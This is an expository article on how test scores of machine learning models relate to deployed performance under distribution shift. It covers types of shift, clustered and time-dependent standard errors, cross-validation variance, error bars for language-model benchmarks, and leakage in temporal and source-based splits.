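# Forecast validity for deployed machine learning systems under distribution shift

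## What a test score predicts, and how the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to test a machine learning model and the data the model receives in use. It matters because people usually treat a test result as a forecast. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model with a 5% error rate in testing expects an error rate of about 5% on its own patients. This inference is sound under conditions that statisticians can state exactly, but deployment often violates them.

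*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the spread of testing models on data their builders had not seen to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, began to measure progress in artificial intelligence this way.

### From test score to forecast

Developers first fix the model, so that nothing about it changes any more. They then run it on held-out data, meaning labelled cases that played no part in training, and score each prediction against the true outcome with a loss. The test score is the average:

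R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ the input of case i, yᵢ its true outcome, ℓ the loss and n the number of cases. The developers want to know the risk, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the expected loss over a stated distribution of cases. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The examples below use that loss.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list the conditions for using the test score as an estimate of the risk. The test cases must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them or trying forty versions and keeping whichever scores best on them. They must also be independent draws from the single distribution for which the risk is defined, and there must be enough of them. ISTA (2018), an Austrian research institute, explains in its machine learning lecture slides that independence makes the test score unbiased (its average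 over many imaginary test sets equals the risk) and consistent (it converges to the risk as the test set grows).

Using a test score to forecast performance in deployment requires the further assumption that the cases arriving in use are also independent draws from the distribution that produced the test cases. A somewhat weaker property, exchangeability between test and deployment cases, is enough to make the expected loss on the next case in use equal the expected loss on a test case. Observations are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution have this property, and so do cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt alters the odds for the next. If test and deployment cases are exchangeable with one another, someone who shuffled them together could not use their contents to tell which were which.

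The assumption that test data resemble the data seen in use can fail before a system is deployed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company could easily get samples from sick patients but not from healthy older men, so it asked university students to donate blood as healthy controls. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. If the company had set aside a random part of those samples for testing, the score would have accurately measured the classifier's expected error on a mix of sick older men and healthy students, which is not the population that clinics would test.

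### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the input of a case and Y for its outcome. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort the possible changes by means of the two ways to factorise the joint distribution:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the input, stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then given cartoons. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

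In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, an outbreak can make a disease more common without changing its symptoms.

Concept shift, often called concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X). *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) describes a model that uses a flu patient's age and general health to predict whether the illness will end in remission or complications. Doctors later widen their definition of a complication. The same kinds of patients keep arriving, but some who would once have counted as remissions now count as complications.

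These categories can overlap. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and that 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have a cough. By Bayes' rule, a coughing patient has a 31% chance of being sick. If an outbreak raises the share of sick patients to 30%, and coughs remain as common within each group, that chance rises to 63%. So label shift generally changes P(Y|X) too, as González and colleagues point out, and on the broad definition it overlaps with concept shift. The important difference in practice is that label shift comes entirely from a change in the outcome frequencies and also changes the distribution of the inputs. In this example, the share of patients with a cough rises from 26% to 38%. González and colleagues keep the categories separate by studying only concept shifts in which P(X) stays the same.

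The terminology is also inconsistent. Label shift also goes by prior probability shift, target shift and about half a dozen other names. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that a change in P(X) is often called "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift", and that some authors reserve "concept shift" for abrupt changes of any kind.

Real data may not fit any one of these categories. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) attributes the popularity of covariate and label shift to their intuitive appeal and manageable computations. He reports the criticism that neither is sufficient alone for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that combines them. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) give the example of an epidemic in which a disease becomes more common while mutations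 and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. We then cannot assume that either P(X|Y) or P(Y|X) stays the same.

### A worked example

A model is wrong on 10% of cases in group A and 30% of cases in group B. The group is part of the input, so anyone can see which group a case belongs to. The reference data is the labelled data, drawn before deployment, on which the developers measured performance. In it, 80% of cases come from group A and 20% from group B, so the overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

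After deployment the mix moves to 50/50, and nothing changes within either group. This is covariate shift. The overall error rises to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20% because a larger share of the cases are hard. Later the link between inputs and outcomes changes in group B, and the error there rises to 45%. This is concept shift. The mix and the inputs within each group are unchanged, but the overall error rises to 27.5%.

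| Situation | Share of group B | Error on group A | Error on group B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 20% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| After the mix changes (covariate shift) | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| After outcomes in group B also change (concept shift) | 50% | 10% | 45% | 27.5% |

In a batch of 1,000 cases, the last step raises the number of errors from 200 to 275. The model receives the same inputs as before, so it makes the same predictions, but the outcomes are different.

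### Four risks behind one number

When people quote a figure such as 14% as "the model's error", it can refer to any of four quantities. The first is the expected loss on the distribution that produced the reference data, which the test score estimates. The current risk is the expected loss on the cases arriving now. Podkopaev and Ramdas define the running risk as the average of the expected losses over all cases since monitoring began. The future risk is the expected loss on cases that will arrive at a stated later time. All four are equal while the distribution stays the same.

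These risks diverge if the model in the worked example runs for thirty weeks, with the same number of cases each week, and its risk is 14% for the first ten weeks, 20% for the next ten and 27.5% for the last ten. The reference risk is still 14%, since later events cannot change it. The current risk is 27.5%. The running risk is 20.5%, which was not the risk in any single week. The risk in week 40 will be 17% if the old 80/20 mix returns and the error on group B stays at 45%, but 35% if the mix stays at 50/50 and the error on group B rises to 60%. Both outcomes are consistent with the thirty weeks of data, so a forecast of future risk needs an assumption about how change will continue, as well as good measurements.

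A shift of any type is harmful if it raises the risk by more than a tolerance set in advance, and benign otherwise. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful, not on whether it is a covariate or label shift, since a large change in the data may leave the risk unchanged or lower it. In the example, a shift to 95% group A and 5% group B would lower the error to 11%.

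Whether a change counts as harmful depends on how the operator defines the tolerance. If the operator allows five percentage points above the reference risk, the limit is 19%, and the change of mix is harmful because it raises the risk to 20%. If the allowance is half the reference risk, the limit is 21%, and the same change is benign. The result also depends on which risk is compared with the limit. The current risk exceeds 19% in week 11, when the mix changes, but the running risk exceeds it only in week 25 because it includes the low-risk early weeks. Anyone using a test for harmful shift therefore has to specify which of the two risks it tracks.

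### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Any type of shift can happen at any speed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes each change by the points where it starts and is complete. In a sudden change, these points coincide. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on consumer behaviour as an example of sudden change.

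In a gradual change, strictly defined, the old and new relationships both operate during a transition period, with a growing share of cases following the new one. Halfway through, half of the cases in group B would still have a 30% error rate and half would have a 45% rate, for an average of 37.5%. Many authors reserve the word "incremental" for a different process, in which a single relationship changes a little at each step, as when payment fraudsters slowly switch from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots. Both kinds are hard to detect early. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) observes that the first few cases from a new source are easy to mistake for random noise.

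Recurring change brings back earlier conditions. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a product recommender that works all winter but keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. This is the easiest of the patterns to forecast, because last December's data may describe next December better than last month's data does.

### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

Outcomes are often slow or expensive to collect, but inputs are available as soon as the model runs. In the worked example, the inputs are enough to reveal the covariate shift, because counting the cases in each group shows the split changing from 80/20 to 50/50. Reweighting the old group error rates by the new shares also gives the correct overall error rate, 20%, without any new labels.

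An operator cannot detect the concept shift from unlabelled cases alone if it leaves P(X) unchanged. The operator could track the average of a feature, the share of positive predictions or the model's average confidence. With the model fixed, these and all other statistics computed from unlabelled cases are functions of the inputs, so their distributions depend only on P(X). An alarm built on one of them will therefore go off exactly as often after the shift as it did by mistake before it. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example: if every cat became a dog overnight and every dog a cat, but the pictures stayed the same, nobody could distinguish the new situation from the old one without labels.

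*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test of this limit in which pure concept shift left the label-free indicators exactly unchanged in every time window and in both domains studied. The argument above guarantees that result, so the test mostly confirms that the software does what the mathematics requires. Detectors that watch only inputs rely on the assumption that P(X) and P(Y|X) tend to change together, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains. That assumption may well hold in a given application, but the inputs cannot confirm it.

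The difficulty remains even when the shift is visible. An operator who sees the mix move to 50/50 and knows that the error on group A is still 10% can conclude only that the total error is between 5% and 55%, depending on the error on group B. The 20% figure assumes that group B's error has not changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, labelled reference data and unlabelled new inputs determine the new accuracy if and only if they determine the new P(Y|X). Without an assumption about the shift, they determine neither. No single method of estimating accuracy without labels can therefore work for every kind of shift.

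They illustrate this with one set of inputs that fits both a covariate shift and a label shift. The clinic example from earlier shows the same thing with numbers. Suppose the model calls a patient sick whenever the patient coughs. On the reference data it is wrong about 20% of patients: 2% are sick without a cough, and 18% cough without being sick. Now the share of coughing patients rises from 26% to 38%. If the outbreak caused the rise, 30% of patients are sick and the error is still 20% (6% plus 14%). If instead a nurse has begun to refer more people to the clinic only because they cough, P(Y|X) stays the same and the error rises to 28%. The unlabelled records are identical in both cases, but the shift is benign in the first and, at a tolerance of five points, harmful in the second.

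Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for models that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. They construct two deployment distributions that share the same inputs and labelled reference data but require different cut-offs for admitting a label to the set. Even an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs, which would determine P(X) exactly, would not show which of the two distributions the model faces.

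## What a standard error assumes

An operator can score a system's predictions only on cases that have labels. Those cases are a sample, and a different sample would have given a different test score. The standard error estimates the standard deviation of the score across many samples drawn the same way.

Write ℓᵢ for the loss on case i. Whatever the data look like, the variance of the average of n losses is

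Var(R̂) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

If the cases are independent, every term with i ≠ j is zero and only the n variances remain. If all the cases also come from one fixed distribution, those variances equal a single value σ², and the whole expression shrinks to σ²/n. Putting s, the standard deviation of the observed losses, in place of the unknown σ gives the standard error:

SE = s/√n

The derivation also requires a fixed model. If training is part of what varies, all the losses from one trained model depend on the same training run, so they are not independent. Finally, the usual 95% interval, R̂ ± 1.96 SE, requires enough cases for the average to be roughly normally distributed, by the central limit theorem.

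For a model with 90% accuracy on 10,000 cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6%. This interval is valid for a single analysis at a sample size chosen in advance, but not if an operator recomputes it every week and acts on the first bad value.

The standard error formula can remain nearly accurate even when the data don't come from one fixed distribution. Suppose the error rate is 14% for the first 5,000 cases and 20% for the other 5,000, and the cases are independent. The formula gives a standard error of 0.376 percentage points, and the correct value is 0.374. But the score then estimates the average of the two rates, not the current risk. Failures of the other assumptions make the standard error less accurate than this one does.

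### Cases that come in groups

Test cases often share a patient, a hospital or a document, and a model that fails on one case from a group tends to fail on others from the same group. Statisticians call such groups clusters. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the losses on two cases from the same cluster. If every cluster has m cases, each case has m − 1 neighbours whose losses have covariance ρσ² with its own. Adding these terms back into the double sum gives

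Var(R̂) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Suppose the 10,000 cases come from 200 hospitals with 50 patients each, and ρ is 0.1. If the model is wrong about one patient, the chance that it is wrong about another from the same hospital is then 19% instead of 10%. Even this small correlation gives a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, which raises the standard error from 0.3 to about 0.73 points. The effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision, is about 1,700. Collecting more patients from the same 200 hospitals would hardly help, because even with unlimited patients from each, the standard error would still be 0.67 points.

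In practice nobody knows ρ, and clusters differ in size. A cluster-robust standard error avoids both problems by working with totals:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (ℓᵢ − R̂) )² )

The analyst subtracts the overall average from each loss, adds up the differences within each cluster, squares each cluster's total and sums the squares. A cluster adds little to this sum if its differences cancel out and a lot if they all have the same sign. A cluster bootstrap gives much the same result by simulation. The analyst draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the recomputed scores is the standard error.

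*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) extends the cluster-robust method to metrics that are not simple averages, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of true cases it catches. The extended method estimates how the counts of each combination of predicted and true label vary between clusters, then uses a linear approximation to convert that variation into a standard error for the metric. The guarantee holds for a fixed model as the number of clusters grows. It requires independent clusters of bounded size and the same expected mix of right and wrong predictions for every case. This last condition means that differences between hospitals are treated as random variation among interchangeable hospitals.

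### Errors that persist over time

Cases can also depend on one another without forming clear groups. If the lens of an inspection camera gets dirty, the model will make more errors until someone cleans it. Let γₖ be the covariance between the losses on two cases that are k places apart in time. In a long series, the variance of the average is then approximately the long-run variance divided by n:

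σ²_LR = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

Suppose neighbouring losses have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. For a model with a 10% error rate, the chance of an error is then 55% just after an error and 5% just after a correct answer. The long-run variance is σ² × (1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …)) = 3σ². Tripling the variance raises the standard error from 0.3 to 0.52 points, so the 10,000 cases give about the same precision as 3,300 independent ones.

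An analyst cannot estimate the long-run variance by adding up the sample covariances at every possible distance. Deviations from a sample average always sum to zero, so that total is zero for any data set. The estimator that Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published in 1987 stops at a maximum distance L and gives less weight to larger distances:

σ̂²_LR = γ̂₀ + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/(L + 1)) γ̂ₖ, for k from 1 to L

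The declining weights keep the estimate from being negative, but they also make it too small when errors persist. In the example, where the correct multiple of σ² is 3, the estimator gives about 2.2 with L = 4 and about 2.6 with L = 10, even if the covariances are known exactly. A larger L reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier, so L has to grow with the length of the series, but more slowly. The method also assumes that the average loss and the covariances stay constant over the period, and that dependence fades as observations get further apart in time. Tests of whether one forecasting method beats another use the same long-run variance.

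A block bootstrap applies the cluster bootstrap to time. It draws runs of consecutive cases at random, joins them into an artificial series of the original length, and computes the average. The spread of that average over many repetitions is the standard error. Joining blocks preserves the dependence within each one but breaks it at the joins, so the blocks must be much longer than the dependence lasts, and there must be many of them. With 10,000 cases, there are 100 separate blocks of 100, which is enough if the lens stays dirty for ten cases at a time. If it stays dirty for 5,000, the data contain only about two independent episodes, too few for a reliable standard error at any block length.

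### Too few clusters

Cluster-robust methods have the same weakness. Their accuracy depends on the number of clusters, not the number of cases. If all the data come from one cluster, the deviations sum to zero, so the formula returns a standard error of zero. With only a few clusters, the estimated standard error tends to be too small.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much this matters on language model benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic contains variants of school mathematics problems, made by changing the details in fixed templates. Qiu generated answers with a small 2024 mathematics model and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty but from different numbers of templates. The table shows the actual spread of the score and the coverage of two nominal 95% intervals, which is the share of draws in which the interval contained the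 model's score on the full pool.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage, assuming independence | Coverage, bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The interval that assumes independence stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, even though the true spread more than tripled. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so further variants of one template added little information. Bootstrapping over templates corrected most of the problem with 20 templates but not with 10.

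The bootstrap also performed poorly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, even though correlation within repositories was weak, typically about 0.035. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two repositories, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval had 53% coverage. When all 40 came from one repository, coverage was 0%. Econometricians have developed corrections for small numbers of clusters. Qiu notes that these help but still rely on the clusters in the sample, and a single cluster provides no information about how clusters vary.

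Qiu corrects the ordinary standard error by multiplying it by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), with ρ taken from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark. This brought coverage on the concentrated designs to between 93% and 98%, but coverage fell as low as 76% for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The correction also depends on the new model's ρ being close to the value used. Across 129 systems on SWE-bench, ρ mostly lay between 0.007 and 0.073, so a value taken from a few of them fits a typical system but can be far off for a particular one.

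The simple design effect also assumes an unlimited supply of clusters. Only ten SWE-bench repositories have five or more tasks, so drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories covers nearly all of them every time. As a result, this method gave slightly less spread than drawing 40 tasks at random, although the textbook formula predicts slightly more. An evaluator planning a benchmark of this kind therefore needs to correct for the finite pool.

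### Cross-validation and the missing fixed model

Teams with little data often cannot spare any for a separate test set. In K-fold cross-validation, they divide the n cases into K folds of m cases each, train K models, each on all the folds except one, and test each model on the fold it did not see. This yields one held-out loss for every case. The losses come from K different models that are not independent of one another, so using s/√n as the standard error of their average is not justified.

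Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, show that the variance of the cross-validation score has three parts:

Var(CV) = (1/n)σ² + ((m − 1)/n)ω + ((n − m)/n)γ

σ² is the variance of a single loss. Two losses in the same fold have covariance ω because the same trained model produced both. Two losses in different folds have covariance γ because the training sets overlap and because each test fold is training data for all the other models. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds. The usual standard error, s/√n, omits ω and γ.

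Bengio and Grandvalet's main theorem is that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution. They show that an unbiased estimator would have to be built from products of pairs of losses. There are only three kinds of product: a loss with itself, two losses from the same fold, and two from different folds. Their expected values are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the expected loss. Matching the formula above requires weighting these by 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But the weights would have to add up to 0 to remove μ², so no estimator can meet both requirements.

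Repeating the procedure with new random folds does not solve this problem, because every repetition uses the same n cases. The theorem does allow estimators with a small bias for particular kinds of data. But when Bengio and Grandvalet simulated linear regression with outlying cases, γ contributed about as much to the variance as σ² did, so ignoring γ could produce an error as large as the quantity they wanted to estimate.

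A company that deploys one model wants to know that model's risk, but cross-validation may not estimate it. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for linear models fitted by ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population. They also find that the usual confidence intervals can have coverage far below the stated level. They propose nested cross-validation, which adds a layer of splitting to estimate the variance more accurately, and report approximately correct coverage in many examples where the standard intervals fail. The evidence for this method comes from examples, and the theorem rules out a guarantee of unbiasedness for every distribution.

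Cross-validation is still a reasonable way to use scarce data. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) studies how much repeated random splits reduce the noise in a benchmark. If V is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits, the average score over K splits has variance V/K + τ(K − 1)/K, which approaches τ as K grows. An older approximation sets τ equal to V times the share of data in the test set. Under this approximation, if the test share is 20%, no number of splits can reduce the variance below that of a single test set five times as large.

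Eve and colleagues found that this ceiling was often too low. In simulations, using 200 splits was equivalent to having a test set about 5 times larger for ridge regression, 10 times larger for a small neural network and 15 times larger for a method that uses random features. On medical images and restaurant and shop reviews, 20 splits were equivalent to a test set up to about 11 times larger. The gain was largest for algorithms whose errors changed most from one split to the next. After three splits, an analyst can estimate how much the losses on shared test cases agree to judge whether more splits are worth computing.

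These gains are in how precisely a benchmark measures a learning algorithm's performance, averaged over training sets. They do not provide the missing variance estimate. More splits helped rank algorithms correctly, but a significance test within a single cross-validation run detected the differences far less often, and adding splits did not change that. All the splits come from the same data set, so they contain no information about a distribution that the data set does not represent.

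### Error bars for language-model evaluations

Developers usually test large language models as fixed models on a fixed list of questions, which avoids the difficulties of cross-validation but not those of clusters and small samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. Miller recommends reporting a standard error next to every score, and using cluster-robust standard errors when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, correcting for clusters raised the standard error for one of Anthropic's models from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51, so an evaluator cannot tell how large the correction will be just from knowing that the questions are clustered.

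Newer evaluations show similar effects. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents stay within EU law, using 600 requests generated from 60 hand-written prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a legality rate of 49.5%, with an ordinary 95% interval of 45.7% to 53.2% and a clustered one of 40.2% to 58.8%. GPT-4.1 looks clearly better than DeepSeek Chat v3 on the ordinary intervals, since DeepSeek's ends at 44.0%, but the two models' clustered intervals overlap heavily. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the correct values 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

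Overlapping intervals are a crude way to compare two models that answered the same questions, though. Miller recommends a paired analysis, which computes the difference between the two scores on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Equivalently,

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. If each model has a standard error of 0.3 points and r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 points, compared with 0.42 if the analyst ignores the pairing. Even so, benchmarks need to be fairly large. With the same correlation and no randomness in the answers, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time, in a test with a 5% false-positive rate, takes 969 independent questions.

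Language models also give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Sampling K answers to each question and averaging their scores divides the variance from this randomness by K, but leaves the variance from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer reduces the total variance by a third, and unlimited answers reduce it by two thirds. An analyst who counts every answer as a separate case repeats the clustering mistake. Miller also advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls it. A question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time can become one that it always answers correctly. The randomness then becomes variation between questions, which sampling more answers does not reduce.

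Miller's intervals rely on the normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this is a mistake on small benchmarks, which are increasingly common because expert questions are expensive. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, s is zero and the interval has zero width. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 92.5% of the time. The clustered and paired versions also had coverage below the nominal level on small samples.

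For independent right-or-wrong questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that always stays between 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both put the lower limit at about 84%. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the right coverage at every sample size. The simulations were somewhat tilted towards the Bayesian methods, because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that those methods assumed. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried mismatched distributions, and found that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals. The Wilson interval did well without assuming any distribution of true accuracies.

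The disagreement here is smaller than the title suggests. Miller relies on a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands. They don't name a cut-off, because the number needed depends on the case. When questions are independent, the Wilson interval is a simple, safe default that takes no extra work. Dependence between questions is the bigger danger. In Qiu's experiment, coverage fell to 92.5% with 100 independent questions and to 51% with 100 questions from ten templates.

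### Variation between months

All the corrections so far concern the period in which the test data arose. A forecast concerns another period. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies from month to month around a stable average μ, with a standard deviation of τ = 2 points, and that the months are independent. The accuracy measured in month t is then

x_t = μ + a_t + e_t

where a_t is the month's own deviation, with variance τ², and e_t is the sampling error, with variance σ²/n. A standard error computed from one month's data estimates only the spread of e_t. A larger test set makes e_t smaller but leaves a_t exactly as it was, since every case in the month shares it.

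The month is therefore a cluster, and a test set from a single month contains one cluster. With 90% average accuracy, a standard deviation of 2 points between months corresponds to an intraclass correlation of only 0.0044. In a cluster of 10,000 cases, this gives a design effect of about 45 and raises the standard error from 0.3 to 2.0 points. No analysis of that month's data alone can reveal this increase, for the same reason that the bootstrap failed on tasks from a single repository.

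Even if μ were known exactly, next month's accuracy would have a standard deviation of 2 points, giving a 95% range of roughly ±4 points. If the forecast is last month's accuracy, both months deviate from the average, and the standard deviation of the forecast error is at least √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points. No number of test cases would lower either figure.

To measure this uncertainty, the operator needs scores from several months and has to treat the months, not the cases, as the units. With k monthly scores, average x̄ and standard deviation s_m, the 95% prediction interval for the next score is

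x̄ ± t × s_m × √(1 + 1/k)

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, a value that allows for having estimated s_m from few months. Under the root, the 1 stands for the variation of the coming month and 1/k for the uncertainty about the average. Twelve months with an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 2 points give 90 ± 4.6 points. Three months with the same average and standard deviation give 90 ± 9.9. One month gives no interval at all, because it has no standard deviation.

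The formula forecasts next month's measured score on a test set of about the same size, so s_m includes sampling error. This error hardly matters at 10,000 cases a month. At 200 cases, it has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so monthly scores will vary by about 2.9 points even though the true accuracy varies by only 2. Subtracting the average squared standard error from s_m² estimates τ², but only roughly when there are few months.

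The interval is valid if past and future months are independent draws from one normal distribution. Exchangeability alone does not guarantee 95% coverage for this formula, but without something like it, we have no reason to expect future variation to match past variation. A steady decline or a season missing from the data breaks the assumption. In the earlier example, the error rate is 14% for ten weeks, then jumps to 20% when the mix of cases changes. With 1,000 labelled cases a week, the first ten weekly scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, all from sampling error. The prediction interval for week 11 would run from about 11.4% to 16.6%, which excludes the new rate of 20%.

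## Testing on later data and choosing how much history to use

The prediction interval for week 11 failed because all the test data came from weeks with the old mix of cases. A team cannot test on future data, but it can imitate doing so by training on older data and testing on its most recent data. It can also leave some hospitals, phones or people out of training and test on those. If the same months or phones appear in both the training and test data, the score doesn't measure how the model would perform on new ones.

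### Random, temporal and source-based splits

A random split shuffles all cases and sets some aside for testing. A temporal split trains on cases from before a cut-off date and tests on later ones. A source-based split keeps every case from some devices, people or datasets out of training.

| Split | Deployment question | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Random | How well does the model do on more cases from the same sources and period? | New cases are exchangeable with the pooled data |
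| By source | How well does it do on a new device, person or dataset? | The new source is exchangeable with the sources in the data |
| By time | How well does it do after training ends? | Change after today resembles change after the past cut-off |

The right way to split the data depends on how the model will be used. If a company labels a random tenth of its archive by hand and wants a model to label the rest, a random split is the right test. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) points out that cross-validation estimates performance under one way of resampling, and that forecasting usually requires training on earlier data and testing on later data. Some uses call for combining splits. For example, a firm that will sell its model to new hospitals next year should test on later cases from hospitals it left out of training.

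Random splits do no harm if the data have no pattern over time. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random cross-validation with forward testing. Forward testing trains its early models on less data, which lowers their scores even if nothing changes over time, so the paper added a control with training sets of the same sizes but shuffled rows. Random and forward testing agreed on 92 datasets of currency prices, which were chosen because efficient markets should leave no pattern over time to exploit. Few of the comparisons described below have such a control.

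### How information leaks into a test

Leakage means that training or evaluation uses information that would be unavailable in the intended use. Near-duplicates often cause it. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's readings of the Earth's magnetic field. Each input is a window of up to 700 readings, about 14 seconds of walking. If windows have length L and each starts s readings after the last, neighbours share (L − s)/L of their readings. With L = 700 and s = 1, that is 99.86%, so a random split puts a near-copy of almost every test window into the training set. Raising s from 2 to 100 lowered precision under the random split by a median of 0.256 across 14 matched pairs of runs, partly because it left fewer windows to train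 on.

Near-duplicates can also inflate test scores when the data isn't a time series. *Refnd* (2026) reports models that predict how well peptides kill microbes. Under a random split, the correlation between predicted and measured potency was 0.599 for a linear model and 0.664 for a neural network, but performance was much better on test peptides with close relatives in the training data. A chemist screening a new family of peptides can't expect correlations that high.

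Cases can also share an event that decides their outcomes. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts how long lines of software code survive, using only features known when each line was written. An early version reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that when a soon-deleted line was randomly paired with a surviving one, the model gave the deleted line the higher score 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers thought this was implausibly high. They then changed only how they split the data into training and test sets, and measured concordance, roughly the share of pairs of lines that the model put in the right order of removal. Concordance was 0.83 when they split the lines by file, about 0.75 when they split by directory or by the commit that added the lines, and 0.72 when they tested on later data. Programmers delete many lines at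 once. Of the test lines deleted within a year, 44% disappeared in the 100 largest deletions, so a split by file let the model learn from training lines what had happened to test lines in the same deletion.

A temporal split doesn't necessarily prevent a model from using features computed with later data. *bioLeak* (2026) gives the example of a billing code that a hospital records as a result of a diagnosis. A model that uses the code to predict the diagnosis will score well under any split but fail in use, because nobody has entered the code yet when the prediction is made. A subtler version of the problem occurs when a team fills in missing values with an average over the whole dataset, including later data. Teams can avoid both errors by computing every feature from what was on record at the time of prediction and fitting every preprocessing step on the training data alone.

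Using the test period to make choices about a model is also a form of leakage. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns against using the test period to pick the best saved version of a model or to set the alarm threshold, because either choice tunes the detector to attacks that are supposed to be new to it.

### The gap between training and test periods

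Some outcomes take time to become known, so a cut-off date isn't always enough. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and the test period starts on 1 July. The outcome for a patient discharged on 15 June may not be known until 15 July. If a heatwave in early July sends many June patients back, their labels would carry information about July into the training data. Training should therefore use only discharges up to 31 May. In general, a case from day t with an outcome window of h days is usable only if t + h is no later than the training date.

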